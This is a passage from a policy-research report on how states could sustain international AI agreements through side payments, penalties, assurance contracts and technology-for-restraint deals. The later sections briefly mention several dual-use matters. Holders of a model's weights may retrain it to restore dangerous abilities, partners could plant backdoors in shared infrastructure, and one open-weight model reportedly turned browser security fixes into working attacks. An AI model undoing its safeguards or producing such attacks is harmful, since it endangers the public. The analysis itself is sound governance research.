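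*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state well ahead in the AI race may prefer to stay outside a treaty that treats all states equally. In its model, joining can still be worthwhile for a state with an 80% chance of winning, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks catastrophe is. If joining is not worthwhile, the weaker state can offer the leader concessions to join.

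Side payments also give members a reason to dispute how the gains are divided. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) imagines three regions that gain 300 by cooperating and decide by majority how to share it. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could then switch to a deal that gives them 110 each and leaves the third with 80. The third could break that deal by offering one of the two more than 110, and any new division could be overturned in the same way. Nordhaus calls this the "stab-in-the-back syndrome" and rules out side payments in the main model. An AI agreement that reopened the division of benefits at every meeting could have the same problem.

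### Benefits for members only

A state that leaves the ten-state agreement gains 2.5. A members-only benefit worth at least 2.5 to each state cancels this gain and keeps all ten inside. If the benefit is worth 3 and goes only to states that restrain themselves, a state is better off joining whatever the others do, even if it is the first to sign. It would give up 3.5 and receive 4, of which 3 comes from the benefit and 1 from its own restraint.

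Paying every member 2.5 in cash would have the same effect on their choices, but the members would have to raise the money. AI access worth 2.5 to the recipient can cost the supplier less, because serving another country takes computing power but no second training run. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) explain in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that a country's wish to obtain a benefit that others can withhold offsets its temptation to free-ride on a benefit it would receive anyway. Environmental economists usually propose joint research as the members-only benefit, and sharing AI would be a close equivalent.

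A benefit counts towards the 2.5 only if outsiders cannot get it elsewhere. If membership gives access worth 4, but outsiders already get 2 from free models, membership adds only 2 and the ten-state agreement fails. Carraro and Siniscalco make the same point about joint research in their review: it works as an incentive only if few of the results reach non-members.

Members may also turn away states that want to join, because in the same review, research cooperation gives signatories a competitive advantage that shrinks as more countries share it. For example, a new signatory to an AI agreement might give each existing member a safety gain worth 1 but reduce the commercial value of that member's privileged access by 1.5. The members would then keep the new state out, even though admitting it would make the world safer. The supplier of the benefit therefore needs to control admission, or the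 treaty has to guarantee entry to any state that accepts the rules.

A state may also join, take the benefit and secretly continue the forbidden work. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, note that "self-enforcing" usually describes only whether membership is stable, and that most studies ignore whether members obey the rules. Barrett (1999) argues that an agreement strong enough to keep states from leaving can also stop them cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. But this works only if the other members notice the cheating. In the example, a secret cheat gains 2.5. If it would lose a benefit worth 3 when caught, inspectors need at least an 83% chance of catching it to deter it, or 50% if the benefit is worth 5.

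### Penalties for staying out

A penalty of 2.5 on every outsider would also keep all ten states in, since leaving would then be worth 6.5 instead of 9. If the penalty deters every state from leaving, it never has to be imposed, whereas a members-only benefit has to be supplied every year.

Penalties can also force a state into an agreement that makes it worse off. If restraint cost one of the ten states 12 instead of 3.5, full participation would leave it with −2, compared with 0 without an agreement. It would still sign if the penalty for staying out were above 11. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, and that countries with little interest in the goal need compensation as well. This is one reason to combine penalties with benefits.

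Trade restrictions usually hurt both sides, so a threat to impose them is believable only if members have a reason to carry it out. According to Barrett, the threat was credible in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals mainly because members worried that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Members of an AI agreement might have a similar reason to stop selling advanced chips to countries outside it if they expected developers to move their data centres to those countries.

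Nordhaus's proposed climate club relies on penalties alone. Its members would each maintain a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In a model of 15 regions, no region joined without the tariff. With a carbon price of $25 per ton, a 3% tariff achieved all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not get every region to join, because cutting emissions that far cost many regions more than the tariff did.

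Nordhaus also works through the choice facing the United States if all other high-income countries have joined at $25. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. A 4% tariff would turn this loss into a gain of $44.1 billion, because by joining the United States would avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the countries still outside.

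This result depends on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate, which the proposal would secure by changing international trade law. A large AI power facing chip restrictions or tariffs could well retaliate, and the members' gains might then turn into losses. Asking a state to give up its most advanced AI work is also more like asking for the $100 carbon price than a low one. Modest trade penalties may therefore persuade states to accept safety rules, as proposals to certify national AI regulation assume, but may not make them abandon a major programme.

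*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with sanctions in a model of an AI race. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful. Ignoring safety makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster in which it loses all its gains. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers come to work safely without rewards or sanctions when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, everyone is better off taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off working safely, but developers tend to end up ignoring safety.

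In that middle range, a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one, but either action also slows the developer itself. Sanctions reduced unsafe work in most cases, and could do so even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target. Rewards helped only if they sped up the recipient more than they slowed the giver. For example, a reward that slows the giver by 0.5 and speeds up the recipient by 1 lowers the 78% boundary to 67%. Few developers kept giving rewards, because safe developers who free-rode by accepting rewards without giving any did better.

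But strong sanctions, unlike rewards, also discouraged risk-taking when the risk was low and speed would have benefited everyone. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice while the risk is unknown, and sanctions potentially more effective once it is known to be high. Their model overstates the harm of too much caution for the most dangerous AI, because a disaster in the model harms only the developer who took the risk. If it harmed everyone, the case for sanctions would be stronger even under uncertainty.

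### Agreements that start only when everyone signs

A government may refuse to sign because it fears being one of the few that do. An assurance contract removes this fear by binding no state until enough have signed. If the ten-state agreement needs all ten signatures, a state that signs loses nothing when another refuses. When the other nine have signed, its signature raises its payoff from 0 to 6.5.

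The threat to abandon an agreement if any state refuses to join seems to solve free-riding without any benefits or penalties, but only if the states would carry it out. Nine states would get 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth and nothing by abandoning the plan. If the tenth expects them to go ahead, it refuses and gets 9. It is tempted to leave for the same reason after the agreement starts. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest writing a unanimity rule into the agreement, as the countries that signed the Maastricht treaty did. In theory, any agreement that benefits all its members is then stable. But if a member left, the others would still be tempted to change the rule.

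A lower threshold makes the agreement less fragile but lets some states free-ride. If eight signatures are enough, each of the eight signatories is essential and gets 4.5, while the other two states stay out and get 8. Grabisch and colleagues find that a charge for leaving can make larger coalitions stable. In the example, a charge of 2.5 would cancel the gain from leaving. A state could avoid the charge by never signing, so the charge works best with a threshold that makes each signature matter.

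Assurance contracts are most useful when membership becomes more attractive as more states join. Suppose that each state gives up 2.5 by joining, and that members share AI tools and data, so that each gains 0.5 from every other member. With ten members, each gains 4.5 and nobody wants to leave. With four, a newcomer would gain only 2, less than it would give up, so the coalition stays at four. If the agreement instead started with seven members, each would gain 3 from the other six, none would want to leave, and the remaining three states would join too. Barrett notes that trade sanctions can have a similar effect, because states prefer to join once a significant number of others have.

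### Holding out for a better offer

Offering to pay states for restraint gives them a reason to delay it. In the example with four committed states, those four get 2.75 each, while the six that waited for payment get 9 each. Every state would rather be paid than committed, and if enough of them wait, no states will be left to make the payments.

*Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (Hoel and Schneider, 1997) models how side payments affect countries' decisions to sign. In the model, countries that refuse to sign suffer a loss, such as damage to their reputation, that grows with the number of signatories. The paper compares an agreement without side payments to one whose members pay outsiders just enough to cut their emissions. For any given set of members, the payments benefit the members and leave the outsiders no worse off. But they also give each country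 less reason to sign, because it knows the others will cover the cost of its cuts if it refuses.

In Hoel and Schneider's numerical example with 20 countries, 14 joined the agreement without payments and only three joined with them. In the version where the ideal policy would cut emissions by 60%, total emissions would be 19.4 with no cooperation, 13.9 with an agreement without payments, and 17.7 with payments. Offering payments therefore eliminated more than two-thirds of the reduction the agreement would have achieved without them. With eight countries or fewer, all of them joined with or without payments. Hoel and Schneider warn against drawing policy conclusions from one example, but they note that the effect could be larger in practice, since official payments might make refusing to sign seem more respectable.

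AI agreements should therefore reserve benefits for states that take on the full obligations of membership. If an AI leader gives a non-member generous access to its models in return for a few safety measures, the non-member may be less likely to accept the whole agreement later.

Requiring unanimity gives even more power to a state that holds out. If the other nine states would really abandon the ten-state agreement without it, its signature is worth 58.5 to them (6.5 each), and it could demand nearly all of that. If they could go ahead as a group of nine, its signature would be worth only 9 to them. A strict threshold therefore makes free-riding harder but lets the last signatory demand more.

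States might also make themselves more dangerous to get a larger payment for joining. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen warns that if governments expect large benefits for slowing their AI programmes, they may speed them up first to gain bargaining power. Suppose that a leader pays each state exactly what it would lose by joining, which is 2.5 in the example. A state could spend 1 on expanding its programme so that giving it up would cost 5.5 instead of 3.5. The leader would then have to pay 4.5, and the state would gain 1 after subtracting what it spent. Its rivals may not be able to tell whether it is expanding to bargain or to race, and if the talks fail, the larger programme remains.

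A fixed baseline would reduce this incentive. The agreement could calculate payments from each state's AI capability on a date before the offer became public, using measures such as the computing power in its data centres. Capability built later would not increase the payment. Governments that saw such an agreement coming could still build up before the date, and they would argue about how to measure capability. A baseline can also become out of date. If a state's programme had grown for ordinary commercial reasons, and the state would now lose 5.5 by giving it up, a payment of 2.5 would no longer persuade the state to join.

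Early-joiner terms deal with delay instead. Founding members could get better model access, a longer guarantee of supply or a larger say in the rules than states that joined later. These terms are hard to keep to when only one state is still outside, because its restraint is worth 9 to the other nine and they will be tempted to improve the offer. A clause entitling every member to the best terms any member receives would make such a concession expensive. A leader supplying nine states would have to spend nine times as much to give the last one a better deal, although the clause would deter it less if the benefit were cheap to copy.

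## Trading technology for restraint

An agreement between a leader and a laggard in AI has to last for years, and either side may come to think it would do better by leaving. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such an agreement as a repeated game in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In their model, the laggard stops pursuing transformative AI, and the leader keeps supplying it with less advanced technology. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

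### A race with an unknown finish

In the model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, measured in advances, and the leader starts G advances ahead. In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and produces a new advance with probability ν. Advances are profitable long before anyone reaches transformative AI. Each advance earns a state α per round if only that state has it, and α/2 if both states do.

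In each round, a state that does research also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as an accident or a misused system. Both states lose λ when this happens. A state that receives an advance from its rival does not run this risk, because the rival has already learned how to use the technology.

Neither state knows how much knowledge transformative AI requires. Each discovery that moves the frontier forward has probability θ of producing it. From then on, the winner gains τ per round, the loser loses κ per round, and neither can act again. A laggard that keeps researching may overtake the leader by luck.

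Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older advance, which keeps the gap at G. The leader does not share the final discovery. If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, the deal ends for good and the race resumes. Real research does not come in countable units, so Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule.

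The leader becomes certain to come first, and the laggard gets new technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, since only one of them is experimenting. In return, the laggard accepts that it will lose the race and bear the cost κ.

### How far behind the laggard has to be

In the model, whether a large lead prevents a race depends on how profitable ordinary advances are. Suppose that research succeeds 40% of the time, that 10% of frontier discoveries are decisive, and that each state doing research causes failures that reduce both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 per round. Each round of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 5%.

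A laggard with no hope of winning may still do research for the profits. Each round of research lowers its payoff by 1.25, including the harm from its own failures, and brings expected advances worth 3.8α. It therefore drops out if α is below about 0.33, and otherwise continues unless the leader offers it something. A leader that far ahead isn't worried about losing, but it wants to avoid the laggard's failures. In the model, it is willing to share an advance if it gives up no more than 0.25 per round by doing so. Sharing means giving up α/2 per round, so the leader is willing when α is at most 0.5. A deal can therefore prevent a race even across a huge gap when α is between about 0.33 and 0.5.

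In what Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect, a laggard far enough behind either accepts a deal or gives up without one. The effect disappears once α is above 0.5. A laggard far behind then races for the profits, and a leader far ahead would rather keep its discoveries than share them to stop the laggard. If any deal is possible, it is at a moderate gap, small enough to worry the leader and large enough to discourage the laggard. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

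In their example of the deal, α is 0.9, τ is 1, κ is 4, and the other values are the same as above. Both states keep the deal at a gap of 2, but the laggard breaks it at a gap of 1 and the leader breaks it at 3 or more. If κ is 1, at least one state breaks the deal at every gap. The table applies their equations to both cases and shows how much each state gains by keeping the deal rather than breaking it when that state is most tempted to.

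| Gap | Laggard, κ = 4 | Leader, κ = 4 | Laggard, κ = 1 | Leader, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | 7.8 | −1.9 |

The laggard's choice depends mostly on its chance of winning. In an open race, it would win 35% of the time when one advance behind, 24% when two behind and 17% when three behind. When κ is 4, a 35% chance of winning is worth more to the laggard than free technology, but a 24% chance is not.

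The leader is most tempted to break the agreement just after a discovery, when it owes the laggard an advance. Keeping that advance to itself would gain the leader 0.45 per round permanently, or 9 in present value. But it would also restart the race, bringing back the laggard's failures and the risk of defeat. That risk shrinks as the lead grows, and once the lead is large enough, the gain of 9 outweighs the harm from restarting the race.

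### Why higher stakes can help

In the one-shot models, a bigger difference between winning and losing makes restraint harder, but in this example, raising the penalty for losing from 1 to 4 makes a deal possible. The laggard still reacts as the one-shot models predict. Its gain from the deal falls at every gap, and at a gap of 1 it switches from keeping the deal to breaking it. The leader's gain rises because it has more to lose if the laggard returns to the race.

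In the models by Roussel and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, higher stakes make restraint less attractive because a state that holds back is more likely to lose. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader keeps working towards transformative AI and shares technology with its rival in exchange for the rival staying out of the race. It will share more when defeat would be worse.

Higher stakes also change the gap at which the deal works. If κ rises to 6, a laggard two advances behind would rather race, and the deal works only when the gap is three advances. A government that sees second place as close to subjugation would therefore have to be further behind before it accepted the deal.

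Losing may be worse for one state than for the other. Suppose the leader promises to share the gains from transformative AI, giving up little itself, and this lowers κ to 1 for the laggard only. The leader fears losing as much as before, so its gains are still those in the κ = 4 column, while the laggard's are now those for κ = 1. The deal then works at gaps of 1 and 2. If the laggard made the same promise, the leader would have less reason to keep supplying technology, and the deal would not work at any gap. Mutual promises to share the gains make a pause easier in the one-shot models, but they can undermine a trade of technology for restraint.

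Repeated play can produce restraint without any payment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety research. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between either can happen. Even when the firms show restraint, the one behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits at a point it chooses, so a leader that wants its rival to stay behind still has to offer it something.

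### Technology or cash

The leader could instead pay the laggard money in regular instalments that end if the laggard cheats. But the laggard would then stop learning, so each of the leader's discoveries would widen the gap and weaken the laggard's threat to resume the race.

Suppose the laggard would give up for good once it was six advances behind. The leader would then have no reason to keep sharing technology. When the gap is five, the laggard knows that one more discovery by the leader will end the sharing. If the leader makes a discovery in 40% of rounds, that will take only two and a half rounds on average, so the laggard may prefer to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops sharing when the gap is four. By the same reasoning, the deal fails at three, and so on back to the start, so the two sides never agree to it.

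A technology deal avoids this because each transfer restores the gap to its original size. The laggard remains just as able to return to the race, so the leader's reason to keep sharing doesn't weaken over time. Stafford and Trager find that technology works and cash fails when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If advances come slowly, cash can work too. With a discovery in only 5% of rounds, the laggard in the example could expect another 20 rounds of payments at a gap of five, which might be enough to keep it from racing.

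In other cases only cash works, such as when a distant laggard would keep racing for the profits. In the example with α at 0.9, the laggard's research earns it about 2.2 per round after costs and costs the leader about 3.7, through failures and lost exclusivity. Both would be better off if the leader paid the laggard 3 per round to hold back. Sharing technology would cost the leader about the same on average, but the leader would have to give up 9 at once after each discovery and could never take an advance back. With cash, it can pay for one round of restraint at a time.

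Stafford and Trager mention a further option, in which the laggard uses the leader's technology without learning how it works. One example would be access to models that stay on the leader's servers. This gives the laggard something valuable but, like cash, lets the gap in knowledge grow. An ally that has had such access for ten years may be unable to build a model of its own, so it would have little to threaten the leader with if the leader raised the price or ended the service.

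### Cheating in secret

So far, each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also examine what happens when one of them can't.

In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's technology. It cannot profit from its discoveries until it reveals them. If it causes a failure, the leader detects the secret research and ends the deal. For some parameter values, the laggard does better by cheating, and a leader that expects this never offers a deal. For others, the laggard stays honest even without inspections, because it already gets new technology for free, and secret research would cost money and risk accidents for a chance of victory that may be small. The deal is more likely to survive if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if failures are frequent or damaging.

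In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't demand an advance for each one. Instead, the leader transfers advances on a fixed schedule. This can work when discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their profits are moderate, and each is unlikely to be decisive, but bad luck can still end the arrangement. Suppose the leader is one advance ahead, has a 25% chance of making a discovery each round, and must transfer an advance every four rounds. There is a 10% chance that it will discover nothing in the first eight rounds. It would then have nothing left to give when the second transfer came due, and the laggard could not tell whether the leader was unlucky or cheating.

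*The IAEA Solution* thus supports the limited claim that technology deals "do not require perfect monitoring capability by either party", in the words of its public summary. In each version, only one side's actions are hidden, and Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

Secrecy does more damage when neither side has conceded first place. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A laggard that has already conceded the race loses less from the leader's hidden progress, because it misses out on some technology but would have come second anyway.

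### When sharing creates a more dangerous rival

The danger can grow even if the gap stays constant, because each transfer lets the laggard do more in absolute terms, and some of what it learns may help it take a gamble of its own. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary draft, shows when a laggard would take such a gamble.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, and each moves through three levels of understanding. The technology is completely safe only at the third level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

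The most dangerous rival is one that is behind but still has a real chance of winning. A laggard whose technology is too weak to win has no reason to deploy it. One that is somewhat more capable, and hostile enough to dread the leader's victory, may deploy a system it barely understands because it has little other hope. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which in one example reduces the risk of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%.

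Enmity determines how serious this is. In the same example, if an attempt with the weaker version has a 12.5% chance of settling the race, neither state has to deploy anything before it is safe when enmity is 0.16 or less. When enmity is moderate, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up, so closing the gap adds to the danger. Closing the gap makes the race safer only when enmity is high. Greater enmity never reduces the risk in the model.

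For a deal with a hostile state, this means sharing could turn a laggard with no chance of winning into one that is willing to gamble. The danger is greatest if the deal breaks down, since the laggard keeps what it has learned and loses its reason to hold back. Stafford and colleagues similarly warn that in a world with fewer secrets, incapable laggards could become capable ones. A leader can reduce the danger by sharing technology that is useful in medicine or industry but adds little to the laggard's ability to compete. However, the laggard's threat to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal, then weakens as the leader advances.

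It also matters whether the leader shares results or helps the follower do its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other. If the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because there is less to copy as it gets closer. A follower that keeps the same pace through its own research needs only six months, and one with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months. In Gan's example, an agreement holds only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. Sharing chips and research training would therefore shorten the leader's warning time more than sharing finished discoveries that leave the follower dependent.

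Sharing safety research can prolong an agreement, but it can also backfire. In Gan's model, the agreement lasts more than 25 months instead of about 19 if both sides make a verified commitment to do the same safety research, because a safer pause is worth more to both. In an example from Stafford and colleagues with fairly low enmity, both states may hold off from deploying a technology if its most powerful version has more than a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both deploy that version at once. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though further cuts would help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the risk substantially. When rivals are so hostile that they would deploy the technology anyway, even small improvements are worth sharing.

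Gan's result assumes that both states keep to the pause, so neither can respond to safer technology by deploying more of it. Outside such an agreement, the warning from Stafford and colleagues matters more. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that joint safety research could itself advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or let a partner plant backdoors in shared infrastructure.

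### Where the model stops

Stafford and Trager's game has two players. If there were several laggards, the leader would have to satisfy each one that could plausibly win. An advance is worth half as much to each state if two have it, and if four states divided its value equally, the leader would keep only a quarter. A recipient might also pass technology on to a state that had promised nothing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe extend their model to three states and find that, at intermediate levels of enmity, two tied leaders and one laggard can be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie. Neither paper shows how one leader could keep separate deals with several laggards.

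The threat to end the deal permanently is also not fully credible. Suppose a laggard two advances behind breaks the deal by doing research for one round and discovers nothing. The gap is still two, and both states would gain by resuming the deal. If the laggard expects the leader to forgive it, the threat deters it less. Barrett identified this problem with punishments that also hurt the punisher.

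The model leaves out what happens after transformative AI arrives, and the loser simply incurs a loss of κ. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that gains a decisive strategic advantage and then chooses whether to use it against its rival. If the rival doubts the leader's restraint, it may start a preventive conflict before the leader gains that advantage. Stafford and Trager's model doesn't give the laggard this option, although in practice a laggard might be tempted to attack as the leader neared its goal.

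*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that states should agree on what the winner may do before anyone knows who will win. At that point, a state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but not after it had won. In a trade of technology for restraint, both sides know from the start who is supposed to win. The leader therefore has less reason to guarantee the laggard a share, even though the laggard has more need of a guarantee.

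The deal also depends on transformative AI being some way off. In the Goldilocks example, each frontier discovery has a 10% chance of being decisive, so under the deal the leader needs 25 rounds on average to make a decisive discovery. If the chance were 30%, the average would be about eight rounds. By the model's equations, the laggard would then keep the deal only if it were at least five advances behind, and the leader only if the gap were three or less, so no gap would satisfy both. The laggard would have too few rounds to benefit from shared technology before it suffered the consequences of losing. Governments that want such a deal therefore have to make it while they still expect a long race.

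## What can be shared, and when it shifts power

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can share only a stock of advances. A real leader could also offer chips, model access, money, protection or a vote. Some of these would help the recipient build a rival AI, and some are much easier to take back than others.

### The main options

Dennis and colleagues group the economic options by stage of production. A leader can share the inputs to AI: computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems, either as a service or by releasing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough chips run the model. It can also share the proceeds, as cash or company shares. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds security benefits, such as American protection in a war, and "seats at the table", which range from proposing safety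 tests for new models to helping decide how to use them.

The table compares these options. The comparison is rough because the value of each option depends on the state receiving it. Chips, for example, are of little use to a state without engineers, and protection adds little if a state has no enemies.

| Offer | Value to the recipient | Cost to the leader | Help in racing | Withdrawal | Can the leader exclude outsiders? |
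|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | Large | Hard after delivery | Yes, with export controls |
| Rented computing power, for running models only | Medium to high | Medium to high | Moderate | Immediate | Yes |
| Training, data and research methods | High over time | Low to copy, but the lead shrinks | Large | Impossible | Only until they spread |
| Monitored model access | High if no free model is as good | Low to medium | Small to moderate | Immediate | Yes |
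| Frontier model weights | Very high | Low to copy, but the lead shrinks | Very large | Impossible | Only until they leak |
| Money | High | The amount paid | Depends on what it buys | Easy for future payments | Yes |
| Company shares | High if the company wins | Low if sold at a fair price | Small | Possible by seizure | Yes |
| Security guarantee | High for a threatened state | Low in peace, very high in war | Small | Possible, but damages trust | Yes |
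| Advisory seat | Low to medium | Low | Small | Easy | Yes |
| Veto over frontier AI | Very high | High | None directly | Hard if built into hardware | Yes |

Model weights and research methods are the easiest things for the leader to copy, but they also help a recipient most in an AI race, and the leader cannot take them back. If the recipient breaks an agreement, a provider can cut off computing power rented over the internet, but chips in the recipient's own data centre will keep working.

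Cash lets recipients buy whatever they value most, but the leader cannot easily control its use. Even if a government spends the money on hospitals as promised, it can move part of its own hospital budget to its AI programme.

Dennis and colleagues also note that development resources are of little use on their own. Countries need engineers to use chips, and in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) therefore calls for investment in the infrastructure that countries need to run AI, along with financing and technical support. Power lines and internet cables suit a leader seeking restraint because they add little to a poor country's ability to race. But once built, they give the country no further reason to keep its promise.

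### Controls on model access

A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can decide how much to share. Justen describes several ways to limit sharing. The provider can offer a narrow model, built for a task such as medical diagnosis, instead of a general one. Narrow models are easier to test because they do fewer things, but they are less useful to a government that wants help across its whole economy. The provider can also offer a model one to three generations behind its best.

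The provider of a general model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters, separate programs that check answers and block harmful ones. The provider can monitor use in real time, audit it periodically or leave the recipient mostly alone. Closer monitoring catches more misuse but also shows the provider what the recipient is working on. A defence ministry might refuse to use a foreign model under close monitoring, even if hospitals in the same country would accept it.

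Speed limits restrict how fast a model runs or how many copies can run at once. A clinic may need only a few copies, while a project to automate AI research might need thousands running day and night. A cap between the two would slow the research without affecting the clinic. But a national health service might need as many copies as the research project, so the provider would still have to monitor how the copies were used.

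A leader can also share computing power for running existing models but not for training new ones. The same chips can do both, so a recipient that physically holds them could switch to training. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could classify their customers' work to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Future chips might have limits built in, but this needs much more research.

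Even a ban on training leaves some risk, because a capable general model can write code and plan experiments for the recipient's own AI programme. The recipient could also use the model's answers to train another model on chips that the provider does not control. The leader therefore has to combine several controls. Each one makes the offer less attractive, so an old, slow and heavily filtered model may be very safe to share but fail to persuade the recipient to exercise any restraint.

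### Spreading dangerous capabilities

According to Dennis and colleagues, sharing AI can increase risk in two ways. More people may misuse powerful systems, for example to develop biological weapons, and more developers may reach the frontier, where competition discourages careful testing. Both dangers extend beyond the recipient country.

Hacking abilities have already spread to models whose weights anyone can download. An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* describes how one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Once people have downloaded a model like this, nobody can recall it.

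A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to write working attacks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But people who hold a model's weights can train it further and may be able to restore what the developer removed. A provider that keeps the weights private can update its safeguards whenever someone finds a way around them.

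Model weights get harder to keep secret as more sites hold them, and Justen warns that sharing could give thieves more places to attack. Suppose each data centre with a copy of a model has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, independently of the others. With ten sites in ten allied countries, the chance of at least one theft rises to about 18% a year. Serving the allies from a single site avoids this increase but gives them less control over their access to the model.

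A bargain can still reduce the total risk if the programme it stops is more dangerous than the technology it spreads. Offering monitored access in exchange for closing a badly secured frontier programme could easily meet this condition, but handing over model weights in exchange for a promise to run more safety tests probably would not. Some civilian technology may also help a later weapons programme, as nuclear aid may have done.

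### Shares in the leading company

A state could also own part of the leading AI company and receive a share of the profits if that company wins. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government regulation while people and governments around the world buy their shares. In one version, a single American company leads and even rival states may invest, perhaps up to 20% per country.

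Bostrom separates profits from control by giving some shares more votes. In his example, all shares earn the same profit, but class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. Anyone can buy class A shares, while classes B and C may be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom also suggests that the United States could offer the right to buy class C shares to countries that help it restrict chip exports to rivals. Both arrangements are forms of strategic benefit-sharing in which the extra votes are the members-only benefit.

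A leader could offer a rival a large financial stake without sharing much control by issuing classes of shares with different voting power. Suppose that out of every 100 shares, 90 are class A, nine are class B and one is class C. A state that bought 20 class A shares would get 20% of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. The owner of the single class C share would get 1% of the profits and 85% of the votes.

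Armstrong and colleagues' model can give an estimate of how a financial stake would affect the race. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety level was 0.25. If the laggard owned 20% of the leader's company, and the prize consisted entirely of profits, the safety level would rise to 0.33, because the laggard would lose less by coming second. If the leader also owned 20% of the laggard's company, it would rise to 0.40, because the laggard would gain less by coming first.

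The shares can change the laggard's incentives even if it pays full price for them, so this kind of sharing need not cost the leader anything. But a state that decides to race can sell its shares first, so an agreement would have to require long-term ownership and prevent secret sales.

Current rules also make mutual ownership difficult. A US government committee can block foreign investments in sensitive companies or limit the investors' votes and access to information. China restricts foreign investment too, so mutual ownership would require both countries to change their policies.

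Bostrom expects the United States to restrict exports of the most capable AI in some circumstances, which would leave foreign shareholders with profits but without the technology. Rivals might then continue their own programmes even if they had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect their property. Bostrom claims only that they would have less reason to race than if a closed American project excluded them entirely. In a preamble to a later version, he describes the model as close to the status quo and expresses no great confidence in it.

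### Where benefits become power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing by their effect on the relative power of the provider and the recipient. Supervised access to a medical model helps the recipient without giving it much more power over the provider. Justen's examples of power-sharing are frontier model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over important decisions about frontier AI. A recipient that has the weights could use the model against the provider's wishes, and one that has a veto could stop the provider from using its own technology.

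Many offers fall between benefit-sharing and power-sharing, and their size and permanence matter. A yearly grant is a benefit, but Justen notes that a very large payment that the United States could never take back would start to look like power-sharing. The recipient could use the money as it liked, including against American interests. Similarly, a foreign scientist who proposes tests for a new model has some influence, but not the power of a foreign government that can block the model's release.

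Defensive technology is harder to classify. Better protection against pandemics makes a country safer without threatening anyone. Missile defence also protects people, but it can weaken deterrence, the fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear-armed states from attacking each other. A state that could stop most of its rival's missiles would have less to fear from starting a war, and the rival might build more missiles in response.

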